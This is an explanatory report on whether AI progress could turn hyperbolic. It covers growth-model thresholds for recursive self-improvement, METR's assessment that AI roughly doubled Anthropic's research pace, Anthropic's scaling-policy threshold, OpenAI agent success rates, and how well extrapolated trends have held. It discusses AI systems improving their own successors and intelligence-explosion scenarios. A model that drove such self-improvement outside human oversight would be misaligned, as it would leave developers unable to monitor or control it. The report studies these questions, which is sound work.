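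Future bends in METR's chart may also come from how task difficulty changes with length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than about 30 hours, the present limit, may not keep getting harder for AI at the same rate. If 300-hour tasks were barely harder than 30-hour ones, a small gain in ability would raise the time horizon tenfold, and the chart would look like the start of a hyperbola. It would look like the top of an S-curve if difficulty rose steeply over that range, because the same gain would hardly move the horizon.

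## What would make AI progress grow hyperbolically?

Capability measurements can't yet distinguish a weak hyperbola from an exponential, so the case for hyperbolic growth depends on having a mechanism that would produce it. The usual candidate is AI that improves its own successors. In economists' standard model of research, better software supplies more research effort, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so growth is hyperbolic only if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty.

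### The threshold

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the hours of human-quality research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Let E be research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a formula from the economist Charles Jones:

(dA/dt)/A = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research at any one moment. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

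As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so E is proportional to A, and the formula becomes

(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(λ−β)

This is the feedback equation from the start of the report, with ε = λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β and exponential if they are equal. It slows down if λ is smaller.

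If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then when A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, while the harder search multiplies it by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76. Together they make growth 15 per cent faster, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, A reaches infinity in the formula after 7.7 years.

Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in labour, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

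### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Suppose that effort combines thinking and experiments, E = A^α·X^(1−α), where X is the computing power available for experiments and α is the weight of thinking. If X stays fixed, doubling A multiplies effort by only 2^α. The condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

αλ > β

With α = 0.5 and the same λ and β as before, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3 × 2^(−0.4), or about 0.93, so growth slows instead of reaching infinity in finite time. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

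| Weight of thinking, α | Change in the length of each doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
| 2/3 | none | 10 years | never |
| 1/2 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | never |

Progress is fast even in the bottom row, because A grows as the tenth power of time. Falling short of the threshold rules out runaway growth, but a thousandfold gain in 14 years would still be enormous.

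Nobody has a good estimate of α. One way to estimate it is from company spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, each input's weight equals its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If thinking had a weight of one third, λ would have to be more than three times β.

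The weight α might not stay constant either. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental computing power, large numbers of AI researchers will soon be waiting for chips, and α will fall towards zero. If they can replace many of the experiments with careful reasoning, α could stay high. An attempt by two economists to measure how easily labour replaces experiments was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Better software may also let experiments use less computing power, in which case X is not really fixed.

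### What software research has returned so far

Epoch AI estimated the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. If thinking is the only input to research, growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1. For research across the whole US economy, r is about 0.32 in a well-known estimate and 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication, both far below 1.

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers measure how many rating points each update adds. They also know how many points the program gains from faster hardware, so Epoch AI could convert each update into an equivalent increase in computing power. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so r is probably below the threshold but could be above it.

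Epoch AI had much less data on four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, which search for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions. It had only an average rate of software progress for each, and measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. An average rate can still be used to estimate r if progress has been steady. Effort must then have grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by that of E. If efficiency doubles every three years and the number of authors every four, r is 4/3.

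The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but not significantly so in any of them. One data point per field can't show whether the formula fits at all, and author counts are a crude measure of effort. The model also requires a measure of how little compute it takes to run AI researchers, but the computer-vision data measure how efficiently systems train, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how few examples they need.

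The Stockfish estimate of 0.83 uses the number of computer tests as its measure of effort, so it describes what happens when ideas and experiments increase together. Returns would presumably be lower if ideas multiplied while testing capacity stayed fixed. Epoch AI raises a related worry that software progress might slow on a fixed stock of chips, even with unlimited AI researchers. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex algorithms.

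Epoch AI concluded that returns above 1 were very plausible, but that the data were not strong evidence that software alone could produce a singularity. Growth in software and hardware together could become hyperbolic much more easily.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues work with a broader model. In its core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Other loops run through the economy, because capable AI earns money that pays for chips and data, much as extra output once supported extra people. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, where each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the previous one rises by 1 per cent. The core loop produces a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without any additional people or chips, if

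(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The first factor is λ/β, and the other two together correspond to α, so this is the condition αλ > β written in terms that companies could measure.

To estimate the factors, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both tripled each year, which makes returns to research equal to 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms is worth about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

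The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

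The 9 per cent estimate is an average, so it could be too low for recent progress if the return has been rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think it has. For example, if the first eight points made research only 1.3 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be just under the threshold. The estimate could also be too high, because much of research is not engineering, so making engineers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor.

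The threshold also depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which one recent estimate puts at tenfold a year. Changing only that assumption would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already sustain itself. But with training compute also quadrupling each year, progress that fast should have raised the index by about 24 points a year, and the measured rise is 14. Lowering the 6.5 so that the predicted rise matches the measured one brings the threshold back up to about 13 per cent.

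Two of the paper's nine authors called the calibration of an earlier version "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The safest reading is that the loop is probably below the threshold, though perhaps not by much.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. In the model, if the loop's strength is G and other inputs keep growing at their old rates, algorithms eventually improve 1/(1 − G) times as fast as without the loop. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and 0.9 raises it tenfold. On a logarithmic chart, the speedup would look like a trend break.

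Conversely, a loop may exceed the threshold only briefly, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free only halves the total cost. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

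Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. In an experiment at METR that fits this comparison, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people spend an estimated $2,500 for every 1 per cent gained. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how later models would do.

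An acceleration could also stay narrow, because the core loop needs AI to be good at improving algorithms but not at medicine or management. Improvements to algorithms are also relatively easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

### Can hyperbolic growth last?

Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad mainly doubts that such growth could be sustained. To far surpass human intelligence, AI would have to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, even as good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of the process holds back the rest, and hardware approaches physical limits. He adds that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in what machines can do.

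The objection that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it looks, because the model already includes it. β can be well above zero and growth will still be hyperbolic as long as αλ is larger. The same reply applies to an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, described in the blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded from their own model that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs make an explosion less likely, but they don't show whether αλ is larger than β in AI research.

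Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. In the worked example, α must stay above two thirds through every doubling. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings and a millionfold gain takes twenty, and no existing data show that α would stay that high throughout.

Ord also points out that the equations treat improvement as continuous, while in practice AI improves in rounds, each of which takes what he calls a generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, however quickly the gains grow. Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum is infinite.

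Ord's examples of real generation times range from decades, for a new way of printing chips, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of gains.

Ord's argument from a minimum generation time is strong against a literal singularity but weak against very fast progress, because it still allows a great deal of acceleration. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, suppose each round doubles efficiency and can't take less than a month. The doubling time falls from a year to a month after about 18 doublings, when the software is about 250,000 times as efficient. After that, growth is exponential, with efficiency doubling every month until something else stops it.

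Drawing on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 implied by the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. On the same calibration, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that a 16-point rise on the index had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is plausible if people exaggerate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and that there is no sign of runaway progress.

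He acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The lack of visible acceleration is also limited evidence against hyperbolic growth, since a hyperbola is hard to recognise early on. The main reply is that the loop is strengthening quickly. METR's researchers guessed, from Anthropic's private data, that AI had caused most of the company's recent acceleration. After that report, *Quickly, There’s No Time* put the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent.

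Full automation of AI research might not lead to hyperbolic growth. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if returns diminish or some input runs short. A company could replace every researcher with AI, gain a large one-off increase in speed, and still take longer over each doubling than the last.

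The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to major results within a few years by working persistently through a large stock of relatively easy problems. His view of what AI is good at matches the apple-picking model, but he differs from it on how many problems are within AI's reach and whether better models can solve harder ones before the easier ones run out.

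### Must time horizons become infinite?

Another argument for divergence doesn't involve feedback. A fully human-level AI could do any task that people can, however long, so its time horizon would have no upper limit. Today's horizons are finite, so if AI ever reaches human level, the horizon must become infinite in a finite time, which exponential growth can't achieve. One of the measure's main authors calls this a good argument in a note for METR and concludes that growth will eventually become superexponential.

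The premise that a human-level AI would have an infinite time horizon is doubtful, because people also fail at long projects. According to METR's fitted curve, its own testers fail more than half of 16-hour tasks, so an AI that matched them would have a 50% horizon of less than 16 hours. The horizon becomes infinite only if the AI is compared with people who eventually succeed, or if the horizon is defined as the task length at which people overtake the AI.

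It is also unclear what would count as a very long task. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. The METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do three years of work with a manager's feedback or without it. None of METR's tasks involves talking to a person, so its measurements don't show which.

Even if both premises hold, they don't determine the shape of the curve. Suppose an AI has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If that chance is 1.7 per cent, its 50% horizon is about 40 hours. Halving the chance doubles the horizon. If developers keep halving the chance of a mistake at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially but never becomes infinite, although the AI soon becomes more reliable than any person.

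The horizon can also become infinite after only a small improvement. If a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off at 49%, its 50% horizon is finite. A slightly better version that levels off at 51% has an infinite horizon, even though it still fails at almost half of all long tasks. Progress wouldn't have to accelerate before that jump, so it might be impossible to predict from earlier horizons.

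Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would not make a system as intelligent as a person. It could still be poor at learning from few examples or at original thinking, which the tasks don't test. It also would not imply that AI was improving itself faster, because a time horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of research. A diverging time horizon and a research loop with αλ above β could each happen without the other.

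The argument has nevertheless had a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model with a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to the METR author, changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

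## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research, but nobody outside the leading companies can be very confident about how much. METR published the most thorough estimate on 5 November 2026, concluding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because its researchers were using AI. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

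Until then, outsiders had mostly surveys and counts of code to go on. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what an Anthropic risk report said about automated research. It found that the staff survey behind the report's argument provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but every model he tried implied that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive overall. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

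### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi, who quotes the text at length, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded the most sensitive topics.

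The main published result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them by codename, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models in its data.

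METR was less certain in its overall judgement than that interval suggests. Most of the team believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before, which rules out the simplest explanation for the speed-up. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it thinks other causes played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it lasted. The speed-up also began at about the time Claude became able to write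 code unattended for hours, which is consistent with AI use being a cause.

In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant. One said people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones work.

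Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very unsure how to combine it.

### Could the doubling be something else?

Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

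METR's finding about compute doesn't quite answer this objection, because training compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large jumps. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part of the analysis Anthropic had left in. That is fair, but it means readers have to rely on evidence they cannot see.

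Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

The index mainly covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. It may also miss some progress. METR notes that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

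METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or some other input.

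In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. That is below 2, but METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the speedup was above or below 2.

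In early November, Anthropic said in the registration document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic had planned to make its AI much harder to steal by the time it reached that point, and to monitor all of its own AI development.

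Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, replied to METR on the day it published. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the threshold.

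### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra begins with effective compute. Training compute and the gains from better algorithms multiply, so their growth rates add. Let *a* be the yearly growth from algorithms and *c* the yearly growth from training compute. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, the growth from algorithms must rise to 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times *a*. Using Ho and colleagues' estimates, *a* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.23, so algorithms have to improve about 2.8 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that a point on Anthropic's index represents the same gain in effective compute everywhere on the scale,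 which Lewis would dispute.

Next, she accounts for experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour, and the compute for them follows its old trend, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. This result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments and labour matter equally.

| Weight of labour in research | Labour speed-up for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
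|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 |

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten times, though she calls it very uncertain.

A worked example shows how much this last step matters. Suppose that algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, that each doubling makes further progress about 24 per cent slower for the same effort, and that labour and experiments have equal weight. Improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour at first. Keeping up that pace takes 12 times the labour after six months and 23 times after a year.

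Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A team of ten would achieve less, because its members would duplicate work and have to coordinate. She says her figure matches the staff's twelvefold estimate surprisingly well. But the assumptions are consistent with anything from about a threefold to more than a twentyfold speed-up, and METR gave the staff polls very little weight, so the match is only weak support.

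Suppose AI had only doubled the speed of Anthropic's researchers, rather than increasing it tenfold. With equal weights and the figures from Ho and colleagues, algorithms would then improve 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's earlier survey would therefore be too small to explain a doubling of overall progress, though the workers surveyed were not all AI researchers and did not have Anthropic's newest models.

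Cotra adds that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she also calculates that doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes roughly ten times the labour, which is a reason for caution. With fixed experimental compute, doubling it again would take at least another fourfold increase in labour, and more as ideas got harder to find.

### A forecast that missed

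The AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts less than three months before METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, estimated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. That is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large in November 2026. The estimated speed-up was also five months ahead of the group's AI 2027 scenario.

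The group now expects what it calls a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

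| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
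| Keeping only runs of the group's model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look. Most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's automation figures or staff opinions, so a mistake in Anthropic's data would affect several at once.

A further problem with the bottom row is that keeping only the fast paths assumes the model is right. If something happens that a model gave less than a 4 per cent chance, the world may be on one of the model's fastest paths, or the model may be wrong. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Lifland and colleagues considered several reasons their model might have failed but reached no strong conclusion.

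### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from March to October 2026, from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI calls the gains jagged because they vary so much between kinds of work.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
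| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave agents. The data would overstate the improvement if researchers chose more suitable tasks, and understate it if they chose more ambitious ones.

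Researchers' use of AI agents is growing very quickly. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices by mid-August. By October, the median was $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users reached about $23,000. Experiments per researcher also hit a record in August, but more computing power had become available as well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more activity does not by itself show that science is moving faster.

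People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers attributed every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra to a person, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights.

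The best test of whether all this has made research more productive is how fast the models improve. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's own figure for the whole field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two versions of the index may not match exactly, but OpenAI would have gained about 28 points a year if it had doubled the field's pace, so its heavy use of agents has not produced a doubling so far.

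### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

On 21 November, Naam argued that benchmark time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work, using OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google's document on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The time horizon here is the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the whole frontier on 1 September 2026, he infers a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work.

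For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam uses time horizons converted from scores on Epoch's index, not measured by METR, so an error in the conversion would change the ratio. But he is right that the gap matters for anyone who extends METR's chart to predict when AI will do months of work unaided.

He also argues that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly. OpenAI's two pairs of success rates suggest this is true at 80 per cent reliability, but much less so at 50 per cent. The figures in the table come from placing each group of tasks at the geometric mean of its range's endpoints and drawing a curve of the kind METR uses through the two points.

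| Implied horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubles every five months, somewhat more slowly than the 3.6 months in METR's latest trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data, but they are close to Naam's 12 minutes.

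Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure. Another is that some real tasks may be impossible, which would lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If one task in six is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 96% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 60% of them to reach 50%.

Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this, and he calls the company's secrecy irresponsible given what it says about its own pace. The most useful evidence on this point would be figures like OpenAI's for Anthropic's newest models.

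Part of the gap may also come from whose working speed is used to measure task length, since METR's engineers were ten times as fast as its hired testers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it rates at two hours could take twenty on METR's scale. That could account for much of a 33-fold gap in level, but not for a difference in growth.

None of these figures contradicts METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns how much AI helps people. An assistant that often fails can still save a lot of time if someone checks its work and takes over when necessary. In an OpenAI poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Naam's evidence counts more strongly against the forecasts of fully automated research in 2027, which require agents to work reliably without human help.

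### One doubling is not a hyperbola

If METR is right, Anthropic has had a second trend break, about a year and a half after the field-wide one in 2024. But hyperbolic growth would require the growth rate to keep rising.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could have produced everything METR measured. Under the arithmetic in Cotra's first step, an overall speed-up of 1.7 times means that algorithms are improving about 2.2 times as fast. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength 0.55 would eventually bring algorithmic progress to that pace and hold it there. But because the speed-up builds gradually, a loop above 1, the threshold for sustaining itself, could also have reached 2.2 on its way to much higher speeds. A single year of data isn't enough to tell which kind of loop is at work.

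Successive estimates of Anthropic's speed-up have risen from at least 1.5 in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's assessment. This could be the start of a rising growth rate, but the estimates use overlapping data and all fall within METR's 95 per cent interval. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which METR lists among the reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration.

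The public record of the field shows no similar doubling. Epoch AI's index kept its steady pace up to 1 September 2026. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier for a while, but not once it is well ahead. That record did not include Anthropic's unreleased models. If they are as strong as METR reports, Epoch's index should rise faster after Anthropic releases them or their successors.

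## How well have extrapolated trends predicted what came next?

Forecasts that AI will automate its own research in 2027 extend trends that are only a few years old, so it matters how reliably such trends continue. The costs of many technologies have followed their past trends fairly well for a decade or more. Extrapolations in AI have been less accurate. Of three well-known ones, one was about 80,000 times too high, one nine times too high, and one four times too low.

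### Moore's law for 53 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology and every possible starting year, it used the six most recent annual costs to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

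The usual way to extend Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. A shock is permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the cost of solar panels one year, the next forecast starts from the higher cost and does not assume a return to the old line. To forecast τ years ahead, one adds τ times the average change over the last m years. The expected squared error is

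K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from estimating the drift from only m yearly changes, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast extends more than m years ahead.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with K averaging about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Combining this with the error formula gives the typical factor by which a forecast from six years of data would be off.

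| Years ahead | Cost halves every 7 years | Cost halves every 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 55 |

Even with a ninefold error, the forecast is informative, because the cost in the right-hand column falls about 150-fold in ten years. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model described the errors well. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was usually a little slower than predicted. Using a longer record, up to at least 16 years, improved the forecasts, which suggests that each technology's rate of progress was fairly stable.

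The test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using the whole record, including the years they then forecast, which could exclude technologies whose progress soon reversed. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was one of the 13 they excluded.

Adding production data doesn't improve forecasts much. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that it forecast only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off by a similar amount in the same direction, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

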